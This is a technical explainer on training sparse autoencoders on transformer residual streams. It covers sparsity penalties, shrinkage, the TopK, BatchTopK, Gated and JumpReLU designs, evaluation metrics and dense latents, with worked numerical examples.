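# Training sparse autoencoders on transformer residual streams: width, sparsity penalty, input scale and active counts by layer

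## What a sparse autoencoder does with the residual stream

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes, train SAEs because the individual numbers inside a language model are hard to interpret. Training an SAE leaves the language model unchanged. The SAE learns from activations recorded while the model processes text, without labels for what any direction should mean.

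### The residual stream and its coordinates

A transformer language model first turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a vector called the embedding, then passes these vectors through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token's vector on its own. Each layer takes a linear projection of the current vector as input and adds its output back to that vector. The residual stream is the running sum of the embedding and the layer outputs so far, with one vector per token at each depth.

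Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. *Talking Heads* (2024) gives a concrete case in which language models write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them. The stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that communicate through it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer there are about 100 neurons per stream dimension before that point and another 100 after it. Elhage and colleagues call vectors with this property "bottleneck activations" and expect them to be unusually hard to interpret.

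The individual coordinates of the residual stream offer little help in interpreting it. Rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so nothing in the architecture favors coordinates that have their own meanings. Neurons in an MLP layer are more likely to have such meanings, because a nonlinearity acts on each one separately, but they are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

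A common explanation for this mixing is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a concept or variable that the network represents. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but if most features are absent from most inputs, a network can give far more than n features a direction each. It can tolerate some overlap between those directions because few of the features are present together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a model that has five features and two dimensions. When the features are often present, the model keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the others. When they are rare, it stores more than two features, which then interfere with one another.

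Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Their experiments made Bricken and colleagues more confident in some version of it, though they also found that related features seem to cluster instead of spreading out evenly. If the hypothesis holds, an activation vector is a sparse sum of feature directions, and the task is to find those directions from the vectors alone. A long list of feature strengths can be recovered from a much shorter vector only because nearly all the strengths are zero.

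### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be the residual-stream vector for one token, with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $m$ latents, with $m$ larger than $n$. A latent is one learned unit of the SAE; $m$ is the width, and $m/n$ the expansion factor. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those strengths:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

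$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has $m$ rows, one encoder direction per latent. The encoder bias $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ holds one number per latent and acts as an adjustable threshold. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the activations in $f$ are never negative. The $m$ columns of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary directions. The decoder bias $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a fixed vector that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back at the end to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

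Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty coefficient $\lambda$ times the L1 norm of $f$, which is the sum of the activations because none is negative. Raising $\lambda$ penalizes activity more heavily relative to error. (The newer TopK and JumpReLU designs control sparsity by other means.) Published values of $\lambda$ are not directly comparable when the error is scaled differently. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector, while the formula above sums it. For a stream of 512 dimensions, the summed version requires a $\lambda$ 512 times larger to keep the same balance between the two terms.

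The decoder columns must also have a fixed length, usually one. Otherwise, the SAE could lower its penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the activations to match, with no gain in sparsity (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*).

### One vector through a toy SAE

In this example, $n = 3$ and $m = 6$. The decoder bias is zero, each encoder direction equals the corresponding decoder direction, and every encoder bias is −0.2. The token's vector is $x = (1.2,\ 1.6,\ 1.0)$.

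| Latent | Direction | Dot product with x | After bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.8 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.20 | −1.40 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.8, −0.6) | −1.88 | −2.08 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.16 | −0.36 | 0 |

Two latents fire, and the decoder adds 1.8 times the first direction to 0.8 times the third to get $\hat{x} = (1.08,\ 1.44,\ 0.8)$. The error is (0.12, 0.16, 0.2), whose squares sum to 0.08. The L1 norm of the activations is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.08 + 0.26 = 0.34.

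The first coordinate of $x$, 1.2, comes entirely from latent 1. If only latent 2 were active on a different token, with strength 1.5, that token's vector would be (1.2, −0.9, 0), which has the same first coordinate. A reader could tell the two cases apart from the latents but not from the first coordinate alone.

The example also shows how L1 differs from L0, the number of latents with a non-zero activation. Here L0 is 2. If all six latents fired at 0.4, L0 would rise to 6, but the L1 norm, which measures total activity, would fall slightly to 2.4. Researchers usually care about L0, since it is the number of latents someone has to look at to account for one token. The early SAEs train on L1 as a stand-in because it has a slope for gradient descent to follow, while L0 changes only in jumps.

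Real encoders are more complicated than this one. Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder and decoder directions together. Bricken and colleagues, who trained them separately, found that latents with similar decoder directions developed encoder directions that were further apart, which helps keep one latent from firing on the other's input.

### Latents and features

Many papers call an SAE's learned units "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, calls them "latents" and uses "features" for the concepts that the language model is supposed to represent. The distinction is useful because a latent may match a feature well, roughly or not at all.

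A latent may match a concept only roughly. Bricken and colleagues, whose SAEs reconstruct MLP activations, studied a latent that fires on Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. The latent does not fire on some Arabic tokens, including several instances of the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic-script latent fires instead. On the residual stream, Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires mostly on apostrophes. When they removed its contribution, the next-token prediction that fell most was "s". By comparison, the single coordinate of the stream most closely tied to apostrophes carried different information at different strengths.

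A latent can also reflect the text more than the model. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer, which destroys whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on its activations. Many of the latents fired on one specific token each, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible interpretation for most of the others. A neat description of when a latent fires is therefore weak evidence about the network. Interventions give stronger evidence, because SAE training uses only the activations and not their effect on the output.

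### What the usual measures record

Researchers report L0 as an average over tokens. It counts every active latent equally, no matter how little each contributes, and a low L0 does not guarantee that the few active latents are interpretable.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how faithful the reconstruction is. It divides the mean squared error of the SAE by the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

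$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert_2^2}$$

In the toy example, with a mean of zero, the denominator for the single token is 5.0 and the ratio is 0.016, so the SAE misses 1.6% of the variance. Errors of the same size raise FVU equally, whether or not the language model uses the missing part.

Delta LM loss is the rise in the language model's next-token prediction loss when the SAE's output replaces the true activation. It can disagree with the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to its instruction-tuned version, and compared them with SAEs trained directly on the tuned model. The prediction loss was almost the same for both, but the difference in FVU was larger. They guess that tuning adds some chat-specific features with little influence on the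 next token. Delta LM loss can also be misleading on users' prompts, where splicing in the base-model SAE sometimes lowered the tuned model's loss. That decrease is weak evidence about the SAE's quality, because post-training does not teach a model to predict what users write.

Loss recovered expresses the same damage as a share of a worst case. Write $L_{0}$ for the language model's normal loss (here a loss, not the count L0), $L_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ for its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\mathrm{abl}}$ for its loss after the researcher has wiped the activation out:

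$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\mathrm{SAE}} - L_{0}}{L_{\mathrm{abl}} - L_{0}}$$

Bricken and colleagues report 79% loss recovered for their main SAE, but they regard such percentages as overestimates because a model with its MLP layer deleted is an especially poor baseline. The problem is worse on the residual stream, where ablating the activation raises the loss far more. If an SAE raises the loss by 0.2, loss recovered is 60% when ablation at that site raises the loss by 0.5, and 97% when ablation raises it by 7.

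Other measures describe single latents. A latent's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which its activation is non-zero. A dead latent practically never fires, and a dense latent fires on a large share of tokens. In the main SAE of Bricken and colleagues, 168 of 4,096 latents fired on none of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The number of latents counted as dead depends on the number of tokens sampled. A latent that fires on one in ten million tokens would fire about ten times in a sample of 100 million, and quite possibly never in a sample of one million.

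Bricken and colleagues show a histogram of these frequencies, on a logarithmic scale, with one hump near $10^{-7}$ and another near $10^{-5}$. In their experience, almost all latents in the more frequent cluster were interpretable and almost none in the rarer one, which they consider an artefact of training. Anthropic's interpretability team noted in February 2024 that most latents in very wide SAEs were in the rare cluster. In *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor release for Gemma 3, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) added a penalty that removed all latents firing on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that less frequent latents tend to score as more interpretable. This is compatible with Bricken and colleagues' finding if interpretability is poor among the very rarest latents, good among moderately rare ones, and somewhat lower again among frequent ones. Firing frequency is at best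 a rough proxy for interpretability.

None of these numbers directly measures interpretability. To assess it, researchers ask people to judge latents, or they ask a language model to describe a latent from sample texts and then test how well the description predicts the latent's activity on new texts. Cunningham and colleagues used the automated test on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and their latents scored higher than standard alternatives such as principal components. The advantage shrank with depth and had nearly vanished by the final layer. Automated scores can also mislead. In the shuffled-weights experiment, latents from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the trained one, because a latent that fires on a single token is easy to describe. Both Gemma Scope papers state that the field has no agreed metric for SAE quality.

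### Why errors cost more on the residual stream

Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention head outputs, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. FVU was roughly comparable across the three sites, but delta LM loss was consistently higher on the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3.

Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that reconstruction errors do more damage on the residual stream because everything later layers receive from earlier ones passes through it, while a single attention or MLP layer adds only a small part of it. If an MLP output accounts for a hundredth of the stream's variance, an SAE that misses 10% of that output disturbs the stream by a thousandth of its variance. An SAE that misses 10% of the stream itself disturbs it by a tenth, a hundred times as much, and the error reaches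 every later layer. An FVU that is acceptable at an MLP output may therefore be too high on the residual stream, and reducing it usually means letting more latents fire or learning more of them.

The number of active latents depends on the penalty coefficient, the input scale (which differs greatly between layers unless rescaled), the width and the optimiser settings, all chosen before training. It also varies by layer. If the same settings yield twice as many active latents in the middle of a network as near its start, the middle layers may represent more features at once, or the settings may in effect penalise activity less there.

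## The sparsity penalty and what its coefficient controls

The penalty coefficient λ controls the trade-off between low reconstruction error and low latent activity. In the case of a single latent, an L1 penalty sets small activations to zero and shrinks the rest.

### One latent under an L1 or an L0 penalty

Suppose a feature is present in the activation vector with strength $a$, and one latent has a decoder column of length one pointing along it. If the latent fires with strength $f$, its share of the loss is

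$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad f \ge 0.$$

The slope with respect to $f$ is $-2(a-f)+\lambda$, which is zero at $f = a - \lambda/2$. When $a$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, that value is negative, which the ReLU does not allow, and the best choice is zero. The optimum is therefore

$$f = \max(0,\ a - \lambda/2).$$

The L1 penalty sets every activation below $\lambda/2$ to zero and subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every activation above it, a rule statisticians call soft thresholding. The subtraction causes shrinkage, meaning that the autoencoder systematically underestimates how strongly each feature is present.

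An L0 penalty adds a fixed λ to the loss for each latent that fires, however strongly it fires. The loss for an active latent is therefore lowest at its full strength $a$, where the error is zero and only the penalty λ remains. If the latent is silent, the loss is the squared error $a^2$. Firing gives the lower loss when $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the penalty removes activations below that threshold and does not shrink those above it.

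The table shows both rules applied to four features with strengths 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. The feature directions are perpendicular, so each rule applies to each latent independently.

| Feature strength | L1, λ = 1.5 | L0, λ = 1.5 | L0, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Active latents | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Squared error | 1.94 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

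With λ = 1.5, the L1 cut-off is 0.75 and three latents stay active. The squared error is 1.94, of which 0.25 comes from removing one feature and 1.69 from shrinking the three that remain. The weakest of these three loses three quarters of its strength, and the strongest loses less than a fifth. An L0 penalty with the same λ keeps only two latents active but still gives a smaller error. Lowering its λ to 0.5 reactivates the third latent and cuts the error to about an eighth of the L1 error, with three latents active in both cases.

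Directions in a real SAE overlap, so the relevant strength for a latent is the part of the input along its direction that the other active latents don't reconstruct. At the L1 optimum, the reconstruction error has a component of exactly $\lambda/2$ along every active latent's direction. An encoder only approximates that optimum because it computes all the activations in one pass. Both cut-offs are in the units of the activations, so the same $\lambda$ removes more when the inputs are smaller.

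### Shrinkage in trained SAEs

In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) measured shrinkage with a ratio that equals one when reconstructions have the right length on average and falls below one when they are too short. For SAEs with an L1 penalty on a one-layer model, the ratio was below one and fell further as λ rose. They found the same on Pythia-2.8B, a larger open model. In the four-feature example, the L1 reconstruction is 24% shorter than the original vector.

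Correcting the activations after training removes only part of the error that an L1 penalty causes. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze a trained L1 SAE and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the improvement they got from a different design. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) made a more thorough correction, keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searching for the best activation strengths on each token. The strengths rose on average, as shrinkage predicts, and the error fell noticeably but stayed above that of their own alternative. Since the strengths were already optimal, the remaining gap must come from worse decoder directions or a worse choice of active latents, which an L1 penalty seems to affect too.

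### Why the decoder's length matters

The derivation assumed a decoder column of length one. If the column has length $s$, the latent contributes $g = sf$ to the reconstruction, and its share of the loss becomes

$$(a-g)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{s}\, g.$$

The effective coefficient is now $\lambda/s$. With λ = 1.5, a column of length 10 lowers the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.075. If training could lower the penalty by lengthening the columns, the final sparsity would depend on how long they were when training stopped, and a reader would be able to infer little about it from the chosen λ.

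The fixed column length of the early SAEs closes this loophole. The alternative is to put the length into the penalty:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\, \lVert d_i\rVert_2$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$. The product $f_i \lVert d_i\rVert_2$ is the length of what the latent adds to the reconstruction, so scaling the activation down and the column up by the same factor no longer changes the penalty. The April 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates* describes Anthropic's move from the first method to the second. The team believed this was the most important change to its training setup since *Towards Monosemanticity*, though it had not tested every change separately and was judging them by whether they lowered the loss. After training, the team rescales the weights so that every column has length one, which leaves the SAE's output the same and makes activations comparable between latents.

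Rescaling does not change the number of active latents, so it cannot lower an L0 penalty. McDougall and colleagues use an L0 penalty in Gemma Scope 2 but still reset the decoder columns to length one after every update.

### What a larger λ does on the residual stream

The same edition of Anthropic's updates gives results for SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on the residual stream of a four-layer model with three values of λ:

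| λ | L0 | Sum of activations (L1) | Normalised error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 30.4 | 0.095 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 0.163 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 0.255 | 0.839 |

Raising λ from 2 to 10 cuts the number of active latents by almost 90% but the sum of activations by only 59%, so the mean activation per active latent rises from 0.37 to 1.44. The penalty mostly removes weak activations, as the one-latent rule predicts, and the remaining ones are strong enough to raise the average despite shrinkage.

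The relation between λ and L0 depends on which activations the SAE is trained on, so no general formula converts a coefficient into an active count. On the MLP activations of the same layer, the three coefficients gave L0 values of 264, 70 and 26, about two to three times those on the residual stream. Doubling λ from 5 to 10 cut L0 by nearly three quarters on the residual stream, but only by about half on the MLP activations of a one-layer model.

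Even at a single site, L0 can change while the terms in the loss barely do. Anthropic reports cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 sum by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. The loss includes the L1 sum but not L0, so very weak activations can appear or disappear with almost no effect on the loss. Suppose that ten of the 33 latents active on a typical token in the λ = 5 run above fired at 0.01 each. Silencing them would lower L0 by 30% and the L1 sum by 0.5%. A modest difference in L0 between two L1-trained SAEs may therefore reflect only how many barely active latents each has.

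Comparing total losses does not show which coefficient is better, because changing λ changes the quantity that training minimises. Anthropic's team says it ultimately picks the coefficients whose latents are most useful for later interpretability work.

### No knee in the curve

Cunningham and colleagues varied their sparsity coefficient and consistently found a smooth trade-off between error and L0, with no "bump" or "knee" that could guide the choice of λ. If activations were sums of a definite number of features, the error might fall steeply as L0 approached that number and then level off. They took the lack of a knee as some evidence against a single correct sparse decomposition, and added that confirming this would take many more experiments.

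Their curve for this comes from the MLP at layer 0, so it is only indirect evidence about the residual stream. An L1 sweep could also hide a knee that exists. For a token with the four features in the table above, all four latents stay active until λ reaches 1, but by then shrinkage alone has raised the error from 0 to 1. Tokens also differ in the number and strength of their features, and averaging over them smooths the curve further. The missing knee shows that error and L0 alone do not determine a preferred λ. One could still exist by another measure, and *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that SAEs with the wrong L0 learn the wrong features.

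### Separating detection from strength

Under an L1 penalty, each latent uses one number to record both whether a feature is present and how strong it is, so enforcing sparsity also distorts the recorded strength. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates this conflict with a latent whose pre-activation, the encoder's output before the activation function, is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. Suppose the pre-activation is 2 when the feature is present and varies between −0.3 and 0.3 when it is absent. With a plain ReLU, the latent fires on many irrelevant tokens. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.3 prevents this but also reduces the correct value of 2 to 1.7. A separate threshold at 0.3 prevents the unwanted activations without changing the value of 2.

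Several newer designs make this separation. They differ in what the user fixes and what then varies.

| Design | The user sets | What then varies |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | λ | L0 and the amount of shrinkage |
| Gated | λ, applied to the gate | L0 |
| TopK | K, the exact L0 of every token | The cut-off, token by token |
| BatchTopK | K, the average L0 of a batch | The count for each token |
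| JumpReLU with L0 penalty | λ | Each latent's threshold, and L0 |
| JumpReLU with tanh penalty | λ and the steepness of the tanh | Each latent's threshold, and L0 |
| JumpReLU with quadratic penalty | A target L0 | Each latent's threshold, and the pressure on activity |

#### Gated SAEs

A Gated SAE computes two pre-activations for each latent:

$$f = \mathbf{1}[\pi_{\mathrm{gate}} > 0]\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{\mathrm{mag}})$$

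The gate $\pi_{\mathrm{gate}}$ determines whether the latent fires, and the magnitude $\pi_{\mathrm{mag}}$ sets how strongly. Both use the same encoder direction with different scales and biases, so this adds only two parameters per latent. The on-off step has no useful slope for gradient descent, so the L1 penalty applies to the positive part of the gate's pre-activation instead. An extra loss term trains the gate to open by requiring the gate values alone to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy keeps this L1-biased task from altering the dictionary, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues got worse results when they unfroze it.

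"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compared Gated and L1 SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, giving the L1 SAEs 50% more latents to offset gating's extra computation. At every site, Gated SAEs recovered more of the language model's loss at the same L0. At many sites, they needed half as many active latents to recover the same loss. Their reconstructions also had close to the right length. Raters, who mostly did not know which SAE a latent came from, scored 342 latents as uninterpretable (0), maybe interpretable (1) or interpretable (2). Gated latents averaged 0.13 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, which is compatible with no difference.

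#### TopK

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adapted from earlier work on autoencoders, keeps the K largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss is just the squared error, so there is no λ to tune and no penalty that shrinks the remaining activations. When Gao and colleagues re-optimised the activation strengths of TopK SAEs, the strengths did not rise on average.

Gao and colleagues compared autoencoder designs with 32,768 latents. At the same L0, TopK had lower squared error than ReLU and about the same as Gated. Its advantage over ReLU was larger in the language model's prediction loss than in squared error. They also automatically generated short token patterns to describe each latent. The patterns for TopK latents covered over 1.5 times as much of the latents' activity as those for ReLU latents at a similar L0, with only slightly lower precision. They took this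 as a sign that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations.

Part of the advantage seems to come from discarding weak activations. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a low L1 penalty and then setting its weaker activations to zero sometimes works better than training with a penalty high enough to reach the same sparsity. The low penalty shrinks activations less, and zeroing the weaker ones afterwards reduces the number that are active.

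TopK SAEs also adapt to the K they are trained with. When Gao and colleagues allowed more active latents at test time, the error fell slightly just above the training K, then rose substantially as K increased further. Adding a second loss term computed with 4K active latents fixed this but slightly reduced accuracy at K itself.

#### BatchTopK

TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however simple or complicated the token is. Gao and colleagues thought this was probably suboptimal and suggested constraining the average number per token instead. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this by keeping the n × K largest activations across a batch of n tokens.

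In a two-token example with K = 2, the first token has feature strengths 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, and the second has 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. TopK keeps the two largest on each token, for a total squared error of 1.30. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which all belong to the first token, and the total error falls to 0.30. The average L0 is 2 in both cases, but BatchTopK leaves the second token with no active latents.

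In the same example, reproducing TopK's choices with an L0 penalty would require a λ between 1 and 4 on the first token and between 0.04 and 0.09 on the second. A single λ between 0.16 and 0.25 reproduces BatchTopK's choices on both. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the general result that TopK amounts to a separate λ for every token and BatchTopK to one λ for the whole batch. Fixing K therefore holds the active count steady while the equivalent λ varies, and fixing λ does the reverse.

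*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports better reconstruction than TopK at the same average sparsity. Its authors did not test interpretability directly but expected it to be similar because the designs are so close. During training, a latent's activity depends on which other tokens are in the batch. At inference, the SAE uses one fixed, inferred threshold for all latents, so each token's result no longer depends on the others (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

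#### JumpReLU

JumpReLU returns a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold θ and returns zero otherwise. Each latent learns its own θ. (A Gated SAE with shared encoder directions computes the same kind of function, so the two differ mainly in how they are trained.) *Jumping Ahead* trains the thresholds with an L0 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_0$$

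The difficulty is that a tiny change in θ leaves the loss on almost every token exactly as it was. A token matters only if its pre-activation lies right at the threshold, so the gradient for θ is zero nearly everywhere. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, though. Let $p(\theta)$ be the density of pre-activations at the threshold. Raising θ a little silences the latent on a small share of tokens, proportional to $p(\theta)$. In the one-latent case, each of those tokens gains an error of $\theta^2$ and saves a penalty of λ, so

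$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{d\theta} = (\theta^2 - \lambda)\,p(\theta).$$

This slope is zero at $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$, the L0 cut-off from the one-latent calculation. In a full SAE, the change in error depends on what the other latents leave unexplained, but λ enters in the same way.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope with a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial gradient for the true one during training. For each latent, the estimate uses only tokens whose pre-activation falls within a narrow window around the threshold. They chose a window of 0.001 for inputs with a mean squared length of one. If the density at the threshold is 0.1, the window contains about one token in 10,000, or less than one per batch of 4,096 on average. Widening the window makes the estimate less noisy but biases it by including tokens far from the threshold. The sparsity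 penalty, weighted by λ, updates only the thresholds. Reconstruction error alone trains the encoder and decoder weights, as in TopK.

In tests on three layers of Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more faithfully than Gated SAEs at any given L0. It was at least as faithful as TopK, and often slightly more so. The three designs were similarly interpretable, judging by human ratings and automated scores. JumpReLU also avoids the partial sorting that TopK needs on every token.

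#### How far matched-L0 comparisons reach

Most of these comparisons come from the inventors of the winning design. Anthropic made a more independent comparison by training Gated and TopK SAEs alongside its own L1 SAEs. Both newer designs had clearly lower error than the L1 SAEs at the same L0, and they performed about equally well, even though the team had optimised them less. Researchers who scored 100 latents without knowing their origin found no discernible difference between the designs. The improvement in reconstruction is therefore well supported, but the evidence on interpretability mainly shows that it did not get worse.

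A lower error at the same L0 does not guarantee better latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with K = 1 could perfectly reconstruct every possible vector by giving each its own latent, which would explain nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only the most frequent features.

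#### The tanh penalty

A penalty can also approximate L0 with a smooth function, such as tanh, that rises steeply from zero and levels off near one for strong activations. In February 2024, Anthropic's team replaced the L1 norm with a tanh. The trade-off between L0 and error improved, but the latents were harder to interpret, and the team dropped the idea. After testing Gated and TopK, Anthropic suggested that the tanh results may have been less of a problem than they first seemed, at least for SAEs with many latents and few of them active.

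The tanh returned in the January edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), this time together with JumpReLU thresholds:

$$\lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, f_i\, \lVert d_i\rVert_2\big), \qquad c = 4$$

With this steepness, the penalty is 38% of $\lambda_S$ for a latent that contributes 0.1 to the reconstruction, 96% for one that contributes 0.5, and 99.9% for one that contributes 1. Weakening a strong latent barely reduces the penalty, so strong latents shrink little. For weak latents, the penalty's steep slope pushes them toward zero. The user chooses $\lambda_S$, and L0 results from that choice. Suggested values are between about 10 and 20, and training approaches the chosen value gradually. Unlike the setup in *Jumping Ahead*, this one lets the artificial gradient reach all the SAE's parameters. Anthropic presents it as a starting point for other groups and has not tested all its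 parts separately.

*Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* gives some evidence for smooth penalties, using SAEs trained on an early layer of GPT-2 small's residual stream. Its penalty for a latent with activation $a$ is $a/(a+\epsilon)$, which also levels off at one. One run had an L0 of 13.8 and a squared error about 30% lower than that of a published L1 SAE with an L0 of 14.6. The sparsity penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because the new loss also included a term to prevent dead latents, and the L1 SAE had 3,777 of them against 94 in the new run. A tanh penalty worked reasonably well in the same experiments, but less well than this function.

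#### A penalty around a target L0

McDougall and colleagues keep JumpReLU but replace the linear L0 penalty with a quadratic one around a target $L_0^\star$. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$\frac{\lambda}{L_0^\star}\big(\lVert f\rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2.$$

The user now sets the target, and λ only controls how firmly training holds the count near it. The pressure against one more active latent grows with the distance above the target. It is zero at the target, and below it the penalty favors more active latents. The scaling makes the pressure at about twice the target similar to that of an ordinary L0 penalty. Since there is no pressure at the target and extra active latents usually reduce reconstruction error, training should settle slightly above the target.

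This penalty let McDougall and colleagues set a target L0 of 10 or 100 at every layer of every Gemma 3 model they covered, and of 10, 50 or 150 at selected layers, without searching for a suitable λ each time. Their fidelity curves compare targets and widths but not penalties, so they do not show whether the quadratic form gives better reconstruction than the linear one at the same L0. *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* reports an earlier test of a similar penalty, the squared distance between a target and the post's smooth approximation of L0, which worked but did no better than the post's main penalty.

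### Dense latents and the frequency penalty

Designs that avoid shrinkage tend to produce more latents that fire often. In Anthropic's replication, the L1 SAE had 13 latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens, at an L0 of 38. A TopK SAE with K = 50 had 261, and one with K = 20 had 54. The Gated SAE had only 8, but 4,998 of its latents fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, compared with 360 for the L1 SAE. With K = 100, Anthropic found dozens of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and these seemed largely uninterpretable. JumpReLU SAEs also tend to have frequently firing latents, though in *Jumping Ahead* fewer than 80 of the 131,000 latents (under 0.06%) fired on more than 10% of tokens.

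Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, trace the problem to the L0 penalty. The average L0 equals the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so one latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 500 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand. The penalty controls the mean firing frequency but not how much the frequencies vary across latents. If a dense latent helps reconstruction, the loss has no term that specifically penalizes it.

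Their remedy adds a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency $p_i$. It has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right),$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term becomes important. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens costs 1% more than under a plain L0 penalty. One that fires on 10% costs twice as much, and one that fires on 50% costs six times as much.

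Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely removed the dense latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged. Reconstruction became slightly worse at the same L0 but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. To judge interpretability, they weighted each latent's automated score by how often it fires. A plain average could be high even if a few dense, uninterpretable latents did most of the reconstruction, because thousands of rare, easily described latents would raise it. With the new penalty, the weighted score stayed the same or improved. Gemma Scope 2 used a variant of this penalty, added to the quadratic penalty on L0, to remove dense latents.

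Whether dense latents should be removed is disputed. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the post that introduced the penalty, suggested that they might be directions in a part of the activation space that the model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them into latents that activate less often could raise interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to what the model represents.

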